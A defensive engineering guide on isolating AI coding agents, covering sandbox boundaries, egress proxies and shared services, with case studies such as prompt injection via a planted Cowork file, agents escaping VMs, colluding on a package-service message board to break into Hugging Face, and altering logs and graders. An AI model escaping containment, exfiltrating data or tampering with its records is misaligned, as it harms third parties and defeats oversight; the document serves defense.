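Cline, which makes a coding agent, learned why separation matters from a similar arrangement. From December 2025, it had an agent with shell access read every new public issue. The agent's job had few permissions, but it shared a cache (a store of reusable files) with the job that published Cline's releases and held the publishing credentials. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says that a security researcher reported the flaw on 1 January, and that Cline acted only after the researcher made it public on 9 February. Cline removed the agent but failed to revoke one exposed token. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. It installed an extra, harmless program and was the current release for about eight hours. Cline has since stopped using caches in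 jobs that handle publishing credentials and replaced its long-lived publishing tokens. It also now tests that revoked credentials no longer work.

Read access can also be too broad. *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection*, a guide from the vendor Aident, describes a July 2026 demonstration by Noma Security against GitHub's system. The agent could read private repositories and post public comments, so the system's layered defenses did not remove the risk of a leak.

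The sheet for the shop's agent adds a seventh asset, the project's own code and releases. The numerical caps are examples.

| Asset | Worst case | Required limit | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Test code takes over the machine and waits for later jobs | Code with full control of the sandbox cannot read or change the host, and every job gets a new sandbox | With administrator rights inside the sandbox, try to read a marker file on the host, then look for leftovers in the next job |
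| Other tenants | One job alters files that another job uses | Jobs share no disk, cache or network | Leave a marker in one job and search for it from the others, including the release job |
| Internal services | The agent reaches the shop's database | The sandbox has no route to the company's network | Try a list of internal addresses from the shell, the tests and every other tool |
| Credentials | A publishing token leaks | The sandbox holds no secrets, and a service outside it adds a short-lived token for this repository only | Put a fake secret in the credential store and search the sandbox and its logs for it |
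| User data | Customers' orders appear in a public pull request | Tests use invented data, and the agent can read only this repository | Try to open a private repository with the agent's access |
| Third parties | The sandbox attacks or floods an outside system | Connections go only to approved package sources, and each job ends after an hour | Request an unapproved address from every tool, and start a job that never finishes |
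| Code and releases | A harmful change reaches the project's users | The agent can propose three changes per run and ten per day, and only a person can merge them | Attempt a fourth proposal, a direct change to the main branch and a merge |

Each check should perform the forbidden action without going through the model, because if the model refused, the team would not notice a missing limit. The team should repeat the checks whenever it changes the disk image, the tools or the network rules.

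It can then test the whole system with issues that ask for something forbidden but harmless. These issues need to be stored where agents won't read them outside the test. After the February exercise, staff at Anthropic shared the prompt that had worked on Slack, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack.

The person who merges the changes is still a weak point, because reviewers tire of pull requests much as they tire of permission prompts. The daily cap limits how many pull requests they receive, even if an attacker files more issues.

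### How the sheet changes for other agents

A data-analysis chatbot runs code on files its users upload, and a laboratory may test a model's hacking ability with the model's usual safeguards off. Both need most of the same limits, but their priorities differ.

| Asset | Data-analysis chatbot | Hacking evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Same limit, with hostile customers in mind | A second boundary around the first, and a supervised attempt by the model to escape before testing begins |
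| Other tenants | A new sandbox for each conversation, with a marker test between two accounts | No contact between parallel runs |
| Internal services | No route from the sandbox | Dedicated machines with no link to the company's network |
| Credentials | None in the sandbox | Only a key for the model's own service, held outside |
| User data | Present by necessity, so no outbound network, and deletion when the conversation ends | None present |
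| Third parties | Protected by the closed network | No internet, confirmed before every evaluation, and a live monitor that ends any run outside its scope |

The chatbot has to hold private data, and a file a user uploads may contain someone else's instructions, so under Meta's rule it must not be able to communicate externally. Its answers can still leak data through a link that carries private details to another site, so OpenAI checks for such links in ChatGPT and either blocks them or asks the user. Customers may also attack the service on purpose. Most of Anthropic's security work before launching code execution in claude.ai concerned familiar matters such as network settings and authentication between internal services.

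The laboratory's sandbox contains nothing worth stealing, and the main risk is to third parties. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, the network boundary failed. An outside partner's test environment had internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, although the model was told in its prompt that it had none. Meta's rule would have permitted this setup because the agent had no private data, but the danger came from the task itself.

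Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defense. Anthropic now asks partners to meet the third-party requirements in the table and to state in the prompt what the model may and may not access. The prompt should say "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", which can be false. Partners should also confirm that each challenge is solvable, since a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for targets elsewhere. The second boundary guards against a different failure, escape from a properly sealed sandbox, which OpenAI's models had achieved that same month.

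Checking the network before each run matters because later review can miss incidents. Anthropic searched 141,006 past runs and found three incidents. The two affected organizations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts the search had missed.

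## Choosing the isolation boundary

The sheet for the shop's agent requires that even code with full control of the sandbox cannot read or change the host. Suppose the agent, while fixing the date bug, installs a time-zone package that nobody at the shop has read. The package's code can then do anything the agent can do inside the sandbox. Whether it can escape depends mostly on what the sandbox shares with the host and other sandboxes, because an escape usually requires a flaw in something shared.

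### Process sandboxes

In a process sandbox, the package runs as an ordinary process on the host, and the operating system refuses some of its requests. On macOS, the built-in Seatbelt mechanism checks each process against a profile of the files and network connections it may use. On Linux, a program called bubblewrap starts a command with a view of the disk in which some folders are read-only and others are missing. Linux also has seccomp, a kernel feature that blocks chosen system calls.

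Claude Code uses Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux. In the setup Anthropic describes, a command can read files, write only inside the project's folder and has no network access by default. The time-zone package could therefore read a file of saved passwords elsewhere on the laptop but could not send it out. Once the developer allows a network destination, that file is at risk unless the developer has also blocked commands from reading it.

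A process sandbox adds almost no delay or memory, since it is only a process with extra rules, and the agent can use every program already on the machine. A mistake in the rules or a flaw in the host's kernel would breach it.

### Containers

A container combines several features of the Linux kernel. Namespaces provide the private file tree, process list and network connection described earlier. Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much processor time and memory the container can use. Seccomp filters its system calls. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) calls seccomp the most important of these features for security.

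It is hard to make the system-call filter strict without breaking software. Agache and colleagues at Amazon's cloud business note that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, while a typical installation of Ubuntu, a common version of Linux, needed 224. Blocking a call may break some package, but permitting it lets untrusted code reach more of the kernel. Blocking less-used calls still helps because they probably contain more bugs.

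A flaw in the host's kernel or a careless setting, such as the privileged mode described earlier, would breach the container. Containers can also leak information without a full breach. For example, flaws in `/proc`, the directory through which the kernel reports on running processes, have exposed private data.

User namespaces are a common way to harden containers, but iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, by a specialist in Linux containers, warns that they may make containers less secure. A user namespace makes the container's administrator an ordinary user on the host, which limits the damage if code gets out. But it also gives code inside the container access to kernel functions normally reserved for administrators, and those functions have flaws too.

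### Userspace kernels

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second program between the container and the host's kernel. When the time-zone package tries to open a file, this program, the Sentry, intercepts the system call and answers it from its own version of Linux. The Sentry keeps track of the sandbox's processes, memory, files and network connections. It still needs the host's kernel for some work, but it makes far fewer kinds of request than the package could make directly. An attacker would usually have to find a flaw in the Sentry and then another in the host's kernel.

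gVisor runs in places where virtual machines cannot. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeTravelContainer*, describe a tool built on gVisor that can copy a running container. It needs neither administrator rights nor the processor's virtualization features, and it can run inside another sandbox. Where those features are available, it can use them to handle system calls faster.

Interception takes time, so a build that opens thousands of small files can slow down noticeably. The Sentry also has to imitate the Linux features each program uses, and software that relies on an unusual kernel feature may fail. Guo and colleagues' tool supports CUDA, Nvidia's system for running calculations on a GPU. But GPU work still has to reach the host's Nvidia driver, so a flaw in that driver gives code another way to escape the sandbox.

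### MicroVMs and full virtual machines

In a virtual machine, the package runs on a kernel separate from the host's. If it takes over that kernel, it controls everything in the virtual machine but remains confined to it. On a Linux host, KVM and a virtual machine monitor together act as the hypervisor. KVM, part of the host's kernel, uses the processor's virtualization features to separate the machines. The monitor is a program that starts each machine and emulates its disk and network card. To escape, the package must exploit a flaw in KVM, the monitor, an emulated device or the processor.

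A monitor with more code generally has more flaws. QEMU, the usual monitor on Linux, had over 1.4 million lines of code in 2020. Amazon wrote a replacement, Firecracker, in about 50,000 lines of Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. Both also rely on KVM, which adds another 120,000 lines.

Amazon kept Firecracker small by leaving out much of what a PC normally includes. The 2020 version had no BIOS (the program that starts a PC), no USB, no video and no PCI, the standard connection for graphics cards and other devices. It couldn't run Windows without major changes. It also relied on the host's kernel to schedule processor time and read the disk, so a flaw in that kernel could still compromise the isolation. However, code inside the virtual machine can reach much less of the kernel than code in a container can.

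Amazon built Firecracker for Lambda, a service that runs short pieces of customers' code. Lambda had previously given each customer a virtual machine and used containers to separate that customer's functions inside it. Amazon wanted stronger isolation between functions and less wasted space, and it had to support any Linux program a customer uploaded. Agache and colleagues reported three figures for the result, which vendors still repeat:

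- Under 125 milliseconds to start. The clock runs from the launch of the monitor until the guest (the system inside the virtual machine) runs its first program, as the browser company Browserbase explains. It excludes fetching the repository, installing packages and starting a database.
- Less than 5 MB of extra memory per microVM. This is the monitor's own bookkeeping. The guest's kernel and programs need memory as well.
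- Up to 150 new microVMs per second on one host.

The 5 MB memory overhead mattered more to Lambda than it does to a coding agent. A server with 1 TB of memory could hold about 8,000 of Lambda's smallest functions, at 128 MB each, and their combined overhead would take another 40 GB. For an agent with 4 GB of memory, 5 MB is about 0.1%. Browserbase also puts the slowdown of running programs at 2–8%, though a build that uses the disk heavily could slow down more.

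Since 2020, Firecracker has gained the ability to restore a microVM from a snapshot instead of booting it. In 2025 the project added optional PCI support, at first for virtual disks and network cards but not GPUs, so anyone who needs a GPU should check the current release before choosing Firecracker.

A full virtual machine includes most of what Firecracker leaves out. It can run Windows or a complete desktop, and the operator can give it a whole physical GPU. But it typically takes seconds to start, and each emulated device adds code that an attacker could exploit.

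Both kinds need hardware virtualization. Most rented servers are already virtual machines, so running another one inside them requires nested virtualization, which not every cloud machine supports and which slows some work down. The alternative is to rent a whole physical server.

### Isolation inside a language runtime

The lightest option separates programs within a single process. WebAssembly is a compact instruction format that many languages can compile to. A WebAssembly runtime gives each program its own block of memory and access to only the outside functions the operator supplies. V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, can similarly run several programs in separate compartments called isolates.

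An isolate can start in a few milliseconds because the process around it is already running. But it can run only JavaScript and WebAssembly, and the shop's tests need Python, a compiler and a database. Amazon rejected language-level isolation for Lambda because it limits which programs can run. A flaw in the engine would also breach the boundary. Programs in one process are harder to protect from side channels such as Spectre, in which one program works out another's secrets from small differences in timing.

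This kind of isolation suits a code runner that averages a table of sales and then deletes everything.

### Comparing the costs

| Boundary | Start time | Memory it adds | Software it runs | GPU | Hardware virtualization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Milliseconds, to start one process | Almost none | Whatever is on the host | Yes, if the rules allow it | Not needed |
| Container | Usually under a second, with the disk image already on the machine | Almost none | Linux programs, unless they need a blocked system call | Yes, through the host's driver | Not needed |
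| gVisor | Slightly longer than a container | The Sentry's own memory | Most Linux programs | CUDA, through the host's driver | Optional |
| Firecracker microVM | Under 125 milliseconds, to the guest's first program | Under 5 MB, plus the guest's kernel | Linux programs | None in the 2020 design | Needed |
| Full virtual machine | Seconds, to boot an operating system | Often 100 MB or more | Almost any operating system | Yes, usually a whole GPU | Needed |
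| WebAssembly or V8 isolate | A few milliseconds, inside a running process | A few megabytes | WebAssembly or JavaScript | Usually none | Not needed |

These start times are measured to different points, so they cannot rank the options for a particular project. A fairer test is to measure the time from requesting a sandbox to finishing the first test command, using the same repository for every option. For most coding agents, preparing the project will take much longer than starting the container or microVM, so startup speed is a weak reason to prefer a container.

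### Whether a shared kernel is enough

The argument against running untrusted code in containers is that they all share one kernel. Cognition points out that a single escape could expose the files, credentials and network connections of every other container on the machine. Agents are more likely than ordinary software to cause an escape because they constantly write new code and probe their surroundings in unplanned ways.

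Kernel flaws have also become cheap to find. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes a run in which AI agents confirmed 948 Linux flaws that let an ordinary program gain more privileges, typically full control of the machine. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. Many of the flaws may be unreachable from a well-filtered container, so the total overstates the danger to a careful operator. The agents also wrote a patch for each flaw, and the kernel's maintainers are moving quickly to fix them. But operators still have to install every fix on every host, because a single missing fix can be enough for an attacker.

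In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of an evaluation environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. iximiuz Labs, drawing on an account of OpenAI's presentation about the incident, says the agents at one point used a kernel flaw to break out of a container in an internal service. It advises against running untrusted work on a shared kernel, because the operator is "one kernel bug away from a breakout".

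There is a reasonable counterargument for hardened containers. In *Sandboxing and AI*, the security engineer akingscote (2026) prefers layered defenses, with gVisor inside Kubernetes and tools that monitor system calls and network traffic and can block suspicious activity. An attacker then has to exploit more than one flaw without being detected. Containers also work on machines without hardware virtualization.

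The kernel may not be the most likely escape route. According to The Stack, OpenAI's disclosures indicated that the agents first escaped through a package service they were meant to use, and that the sandbox design was not at fault. A microVM would not have prevented that escape.

This reply is stronger for gVisor than for an ordinary container with a seccomp filter, where untrusted code still calls the host's kernel directly. Monitoring adds less protection than a second boundary because it may detect an escape only after the escape has begun. Anthropic uses gVisor to run code for the public in claude.ai, so Cognition goes too far in describing virtual machines as the industry consensus for untrusted code. The main disagreement is whether gVisor is enough, and neither side has published a test of gVisor and virtual machines against the same capable model.

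The Stack reports that in a talk two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj reviewed processes, containers and gVisor and argued that microVMs were the clear choice. Since the break-in, OpenAI has required its researchers to run high-risk or untrusted model code in sandboxes based on virtual machines. It applies separate network controls at the sandbox and across the wider cluster, so a mistake in one should not let code reach outside networks. The requirement covers OpenAI's research systems, where models often run without the safeguards in customers' versions, so it does not mean every coding assistant needs the same protection.

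### What a virtual machine does not stop

A virtual machine also needs another safeguard behind it. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialized OpenAI security model, escaped an ordinary QEMU virtual machine three times. Updating the host stopped the first approach, and rebuilding QEMU from its latest source stopped the second, but the model then found flaws that nobody had reported. The conditions favored the model because Dinaburg had told it to escape, the host was a developer's own computer running an older version of Linux, and QEMU has far more code than Firecracker. Still, the experiment shows that installing every available update may not be enough against a model that can work for hours.

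OpenAI found similar weaknesses in stronger defenses when it set its best models to attack its own research systems. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the attacks included escapes from hardened virtual machines. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (2026) adds that agents in separate microVMs, when told to exchange invented secrets, did so through their shared processor. This method requires two cooperating agents, so it is less useful for stealing data from a session that isn't participating. But it weakens Cognition's April 2026 claim that there is "no path" from one microVM session to another's files, credentials or connections.

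OpenAI strengthened its defenses and resumed training on 1 October. It now assumes that an attacker may take over a whole machine, and it limits what that machine can reach. Smaller operators can plan for the same risk cheaply by keeping valuable data off the hosts that run agents and replacing a host after any suspected escape. If two customers must never exchange data, they need separate physical machines.

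### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic's products use three isolation boundaries, partly because their users differ in how well they can supervise an agent. Claude Code's users are mostly developers, who can read a shell command and judge a request for an exception, so Anthropic gave them a light process sandbox with approvals. Cowork's users do office work and should not have to assess shell commands, so Cowork runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, with access only to the folders the user has selected. Claude.ai runs code on Anthropic's servers, so its users have no commands to approve.

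| Product | Boundary | Cost in speed | What the agent can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | gVisor container on a server | Starting a container | The container |
| Claude Code | Seatbelt or bubblewrap on the user's computer | Very little | The project's folder |
| Cowork | Virtual machine on the user's computer | Booting a virtual machine | The selected folders |

The last column assumes that the boundary holds and that the user has not approved an exception or connected other services.

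Cowork has six isolation mechanisms, but the virtual machine's own kernel enforces four of them. An agent that took over that kernel could switch those four off, leaving only the two that work from outside the virtual machine. A team comparing products should therefore ask which limits would still apply if the agent became administrator inside the sandbox.

Anthropic found that the established components in the three products (the hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor) held, and that the failures came from code it had written around them. One failure was in its proxy for approved network destinations. In three others, Claude Code acted on project files before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed these by making Claude Code wait for that agreement.

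This is good evidence about where ordinary attackers and outside researchers find flaws, but weaker evidence that the established components are safe. Anthropic concentrated its reviews on its own newer code, so it was more likely to find flaws there, and it can count only the failures it knows about. Dinaburg's experiment also suggests that established components are less dependable against a capable model with time to study them.

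A team can act on this finding and still follow akingscote's advice to build its own environment for testing models' hacking abilities, where off-the-shelf products may not give enough control. The team can assemble the environment from established hypervisors and filters, write as little new code as possible to connect them, and test that code hardest.

### Where to put the harness

A harness outside the sandbox survives a sandbox crash and keeps its credentials away from untrusted code. But it also becomes part of the isolation boundary, because it can usually do things that code inside the sandbox cannot.

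Claude Code's harness runs outside the sandbox and determines for each command whether the sandbox applies. According to Anthropic, a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click could lead the harness to run a command with no sandbox. Cowork's harness now also runs outside its virtual machine, but the virtual machine still applies its file and network limits to the code the agent runs. An unattended agent should use Cowork's design, with no setting that lets the harness run a command on the host.

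Tools can also run outside the isolation boundary. Anthropic moved Cowork's local MCP servers out of the virtual machine because they were hard to audit there, broke when the virtual machine was updated, and sometimes needed programs on the user's computer. They now run like any other software the user installs, so the virtual machine no longer restricts them. Company administrators can choose which servers to allow.

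Records belong outside the isolation boundary, where the agent's code cannot edit them. OpenAI reviewed its models' behavior in training and found that they had sometimes tried to erase or alter their message logs, or to plant code in the container that graded their work. None of the log tampering it found affected the records that its graders and monitors used.

A harness outside the sandbox still reads the sandbox's output, and a hostile test result could exploit a flaw in the software that reads it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) therefore extends the company's isolation rules to software that an attacker could compromise while it processes a model's output. A hosted agent is probably best split between two environments. The harness runs in one, with its own limited permissions and no ability to execute the agent's code. That code runs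 in the other, the sandbox, which the operator can destroy without losing the conversation.

### From threat to boundary

The following table assumes a coding agent that installs and runs packages nobody has checked. The choice of isolation boundary depends mostly on who else an escape would harm and whether anyone is watching the agent.

| Situation | Boundary | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A developer supervises the agent on a laptop | Process sandbox, with password files unreadable and the network closed by default | It is fast, and the developer can judge the few exceptions |
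| The agent works unattended on a laptop | Local virtual machine with one shared folder | A kernel flaw or a careless approval would otherwise expose everything on the laptop |
| One company runs agents on a server that holds no secrets | MicroVM, or gVisor if the server lacks hardware virtualization | An escape would reach only the company's other agents |
| Several customers share the same machines | One microVM per task, with the harness outside | One kernel flaw should not expose every customer |
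| The agent needs a GPU | Full virtual machine with its own GPU, or gVisor on a server with a single customer | Sharing a GPU driver between customers reopens a route through the host |
| The model has strong hacking skills or runs without its usual safeguards | Virtual machine on dedicated hardware, with separate network controls around it | The operator should expect the model to get out of one boundary |

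The shop's agent works unattended and reads issues that anyone can file, so a stranger could get it to install a malicious package. A container on the shop's own server would rely on that server's kernel to contain the malicious code. It would be better to run each job in a new microVM, on rented machines that hold nothing else of the shop's. The extra startup time is small compared with the minutes an agent spends on a bug, and the shop does not have to maintain the hypervisor. If the shop can afford only gVisor, the agent can still run, provided the host has no secrets and no connection to the shop's network.

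A choice that looked right on paper can turn out wrong in use. Common signs are:

- People keep turning the sandbox off or approving exceptions so that ordinary work can continue.
- Someone has made the containers privileged, often so that the agent can run Docker. The work needs a virtual machine.
- Tests pass on an ordinary computer but fail in the sandbox with errors about unsupported system calls, or builds take several times as long. The project is a poor fit for gVisor or for its seccomp filter.
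- News of a kernel flaw forces the operator to stop every customer's agents until all the hosts are patched. Too much depends on one shared kernel.
- The machines that run the sandboxes also store release keys, backups or customers' data.
- Creating the sandbox regularly takes longer than the work done in it. A lighter boundary may be enough if the code is simple and has no access to private data.
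- Nobody on the team can say which component would have to fail for the agent's code to reach the host.

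## Controlling the network and the services agents share

A microVM can stop an agent from taking over the host, but it does not stop the agent from posting private code on an outside website. Preventing that requires controlling egress, the network traffic that leaves the sandbox. It also requires controlling the services the agent can reach, because an agent with no internet access may be able to use a service that has it.

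### Four levels of internet access

| Level | What the agent can do | What it costs | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Edit code and run tests with the tools already installed | The agent cannot add a package or look up documentation | Services that bypass the setting |
| Cached content only | Read pages and packages that another service has stored | New or unusual material is missing | A cache that contacts the live internet on request |
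| Allowlist through a proxy | Use a few approved sites | Builds fail until someone finds every address they need | Everything an approved site lets its users do |
| Open access | Almost anything a programmer can do online | Nothing | Leaks, attacks on outsiders and downloads from anywhere |

Many bug fixes need no internet access once the project's packages are installed. OpenAI cuts off a Codex task's internet access after setup by default. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* also recommends installing dependencies during a trusted setup, then blocking access to package sources before generated code runs. Vercel sells sandboxes, but the advice works with any product.

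This order moves some of the risk into setup. Packages can run their own code during installation, when the internet connection is open and the customer's secrets may be present. A team should install exact versions it has used before and supply only the secrets that setup needs.

"None" also rarely means no connections. In Anthropic's cloud environments, a session set to "None" can still reach Anthropic's model service, and it can reach GitHub through a separate proxy. Traffic to MCP connectors also bypasses the setting because it travels through Anthropic's servers. The "Sandbox" setting for AWS's code interpreter still permits access to S3, Amazon's storage service.

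A cache gives the agent copies of material that a service outside the sandbox has fetched. For software, this is usually a package mirror, which stores packages from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). The cache's safety depends on how it handles requests for items it doesn't have. If it returns an error, the agent cannot use it to contact anyone. If it fetches the item from the internet, it is acting as a proxy, and the request can carry data out. Some of OpenAI's research sandboxes could read the web through a service called WebCache. In May 2026, agents used it to create a repository and publish an application on Hugging Face, so it was clearly passing on more than read requests.

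With an allowlist, the sandbox's only route out is through a proxy. When the agent installs a Python package, the installer sends the proxy a request to connect to `pypi.org`. If that name is on the list, the proxy opens the connection and relays the data. Because the connection is encrypted, an ordinary proxy can read the site's name but not the page the agent requests or the data it sends.

Some products allow finer rules. GitHub's firewall for Copilot accepts either a whole domain or a single path, such as one project's folder on a package server. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an option to restrict Codex to three read-only request methods. A proxy has to decrypt encrypted traffic to apply rules like these, so the sandbox must trust the proxy's certificate. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that the Codex command-line program has a similar read-only mode, which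 switches off SOCKS5 connections because the proxy cannot inspect their encrypted contents. Tools that ignore the ordinary proxy settings depend on SOCKS5, so they lose their connection in that mode. Even a read-only request can leak data, because the data can be written into the address being requested.

OpenAI acknowledges that finding the right domains to allow can take trial and error. GitHub makes this easier by adding a warning to the pull request that lists each blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. Ready-made lists also save work, but OpenAI's list of common dependencies includes github.com, gitlab.com and sourceforge.net, where anyone can open an account and publish. Docker warns that its own proxy can sometimes let traffic pass through an approved domain to a different site, a limitation it calls inherent in proxying encrypted web traffic.

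Cursor's cloud agents have open internet access by default and run commands without approval. Cursor warns that injected instructions could make an agent upload code to a malicious site. Open access is easiest to justify when an agent works on public code in a sandbox with no credentials, though the agent could still attack someone else's system or flood it with traffic.

The person who writes a task should not be able to increase its network access unnoticed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs tasks in sandboxes that by default can reach only the cluster's name service and other parts of the same task. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a strict setting in which the person configuring a set of evaluations lists the permitted destinations. If that person lists none and a task requests internet access, the system does not run the task.

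### Names, metadata and internal addresses

A proxy controls only the traffic that goes through it, and a sandbox can have other routes out.

Before a program connects to a site, it sends the site's name to a resolver, which returns a numerical address. If the resolver doesn't have the address, it may forward the query to a server run by the domain's owner. A lookup can therefore carry information out of a sandbox even when all its other connections are closed. AWS advertised its "Sandbox" setting as complete isolation, but the setting still allowed these DNS lookups, according to *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026), by the security company BeyondTrust. BeyondTrust published the finding in March, and AWS had closed the route by late April.

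The simplest rule is to give the sandbox no DNS resolver and have the proxy look up approved names. Filtering names is not enough on its own, because a program can still connect directly to an IP address. AWS's *Network architecture*, a sample design for coding agents, notes this limitation and combines its name filter with other network rules.

Machines rented from a cloud provider can usually reach a metadata service at 169.254.169.254. The service supplies the machine's settings and often temporary credentials for the cloud account, so a sandbox that can reach it may gain access to much more than one machine. Kubernetes has an optional policy for Agent Sandbox that rejects any sandbox sharing its host's network connection, partly to keep agents away from this service.

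Internal addresses lead to databases, release systems and other machines on the company's network. Google's hosted version of Agent Sandbox blocks private networks, internal names and the metadata service by default but leaves the public internet open, according to Aident's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation*. Other products do the reverse, so an operator should check access to both the internal network and the public internet. "Open access" should mean access to the public internet only, with internal addresses and the metadata service still blocked.

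A list of names cannot keep an agent from reaching internal addresses, because a harmless-looking name can point to one. Docker's proxy checks the name first and then compares the server's address with a list of blocked ranges. It skips the second check for any name the operator has explicitly allowed, so those entries need particular care. Most operators need name rules for public services, whose addresses change often, and address rules for private networks.

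### What an approved domain permits

An outside researcher showed Anthropic that data could leave Claude Cowork through a destination the company had approved. Cowork has to call Anthropic's API, so the API's domain was on its allowlist. In the reported attack, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the allowlist.

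Anthropic now describes each allowlist entry as a capability grant, because approving a domain gives the agent every function it can reach there. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, and when it approved the domain used for conversations with the model, it also allowed file uploads to anyone's account.

The fix is a new proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests carrying the session token issued to that machine. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch web content on the agent's behalf. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers could not distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's request, but an agent that gained full control of the machine might be able to bypass it.

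Claude Code's cloud sessions apply the same idea to GitHub. The sandbox holds a limited credential, which a proxy outside the sandbox exchanges for the user's real one. The proxy accepts pushes only to the session's current branch and limits GitHub API requests to the repositories attached to the session. This prevents an agent from pushing the user's code to someone else's repository, which a rule that simply allowed github.com would not do.

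Before approving a domain, an operator should check whether the agent could upload data there and whose account would receive it. For cloud storage, Vercel suggests allowing a single bucket (a named store) instead of the provider's whole network. The operator should also check whether the service can contact other addresses for its users, because the agent could use such a service to bypass the allowlist and reach the entire internet.

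### The package service in the Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began with a package service that OpenAI ran partly to keep its sandboxes off the internet. The service used Artifactory, a third-party program that stores software packages, so agents could install what they needed without contacting public registries. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that Artifactory had its own internet access so that it could download packages. Many sandboxes also shared the same Artifactory credential by design.

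OpenAI's technical report gives the main dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a message in the package service, asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents get the service to contact the internet for them |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the service |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents brings the service down, and OpenAI discovers the takeover |
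| 6 July | A rebuilt service comes online |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to stop the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to the break-in, which Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July |

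OpenAI had noticed parts of this activity in May, June and early July without recognizing how they fitted together.

OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, each on its own hacking exercise. But about 1,200 agents used the new message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which examined the incident for METR. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

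When agents had no legitimate way to finish an exercise, they kept looking for ways around the boundary. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group.

On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound controls refused the connection. The agent then reached the internet through the package service. A stricter rule on the sandbox's own connections would not have prevented this, because the sandbox had permission to use the service and the service had permission to use the internet.

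OpenAI's first repair removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the functions that agents had misused. But the runs still shared one service, which could still contact the internet. Less than two days after the rebuilt service came up, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

OpenAI ran these evaluations without the safeguards it uses in its products, and an unusually persistent research model led the attack. Ordinary coding agents are much less likely to go this far. However, the agents didn't need to break into anything for the first message board, because the credential OpenAI had given them worked on a service that accepted files. Any company that lets its agents share a writable service has the same weakness.

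### Keeping runs apart

Two runs are isolated only if neither can leave anything that the other will read. Separate virtual machines are not enough if they share a package service, build cache or storage folder. Cline's shared cache, described earlier, connected an agent that read public issues to the job that published releases.

Runs should therefore share no writable state. They can read the same packages, but each should write only to its own storage, which the operator deletes or reviews after the run. The operator should test this separation instead of relying on a label such as "read-only". Wijk and colleagues found that agents could post to the July message board with only the permissions needed to install packages. The agents could also see which packages other agents were fetching, because Artifactory does not keep its users' activity separate.

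Each run also needs its own identity. If a thousand sandboxes share a credential, the operator cannot tell from the service's log which one behaved oddly, or cut off one without cutting off all. But separate identities alone do not isolate runs. The July board appeared after OpenAI had withdrawn the shared credential.

Finally, no supporting service should have wider access than the sandbox it serves. An operator can apply this rule to a package mirror by splitting it in two. A downloader with internet access fetches packages on a list that the operator controls and places them in storage. A second server, with no route to the internet, gives sandboxes read access to that storage. An agent that took over the second server would gain no new connections. However, an agent that needs an unlisted package has to wait until someone adds it.

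Package mirrors can compromise evaluations by exposing answers, even when agents can only read from them. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that agents in training obtained answers from DeepSeek's package mirrors. The paper does not explain how, but if a task is to repair an old version of a library, the next release could easily contain the fix. A laboratory can prevent that kind of leak by giving each task a mirror that contains only packages published before a set date.

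### How OpenAI and DeepSeek restrict their sandboxes

When OpenAI understood what had happened, it blocked all outbound access from its research sandboxes and removed Artifactory from their environment. The longer-term design bars high-risk or untrusted workloads from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service. Those that need web content may use only a cached service. For other research workloads, OpenAI considers requests for live pages case by case.

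The two independent layers of network control described earlier, at the sandbox and across the cluster, enforce these limits. Neither workloads nor compromised services should be able to alter these layers or create routes around them. OpenAI included the requirement about routes because, late in the incident, agents obtained credentials for its cloud systems and created public entry points that may have exposed part of its internal network to the internet.

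OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxes can still reach, and it has written new alerting and shutdown rules. Its August report describes much of this work as unfinished.

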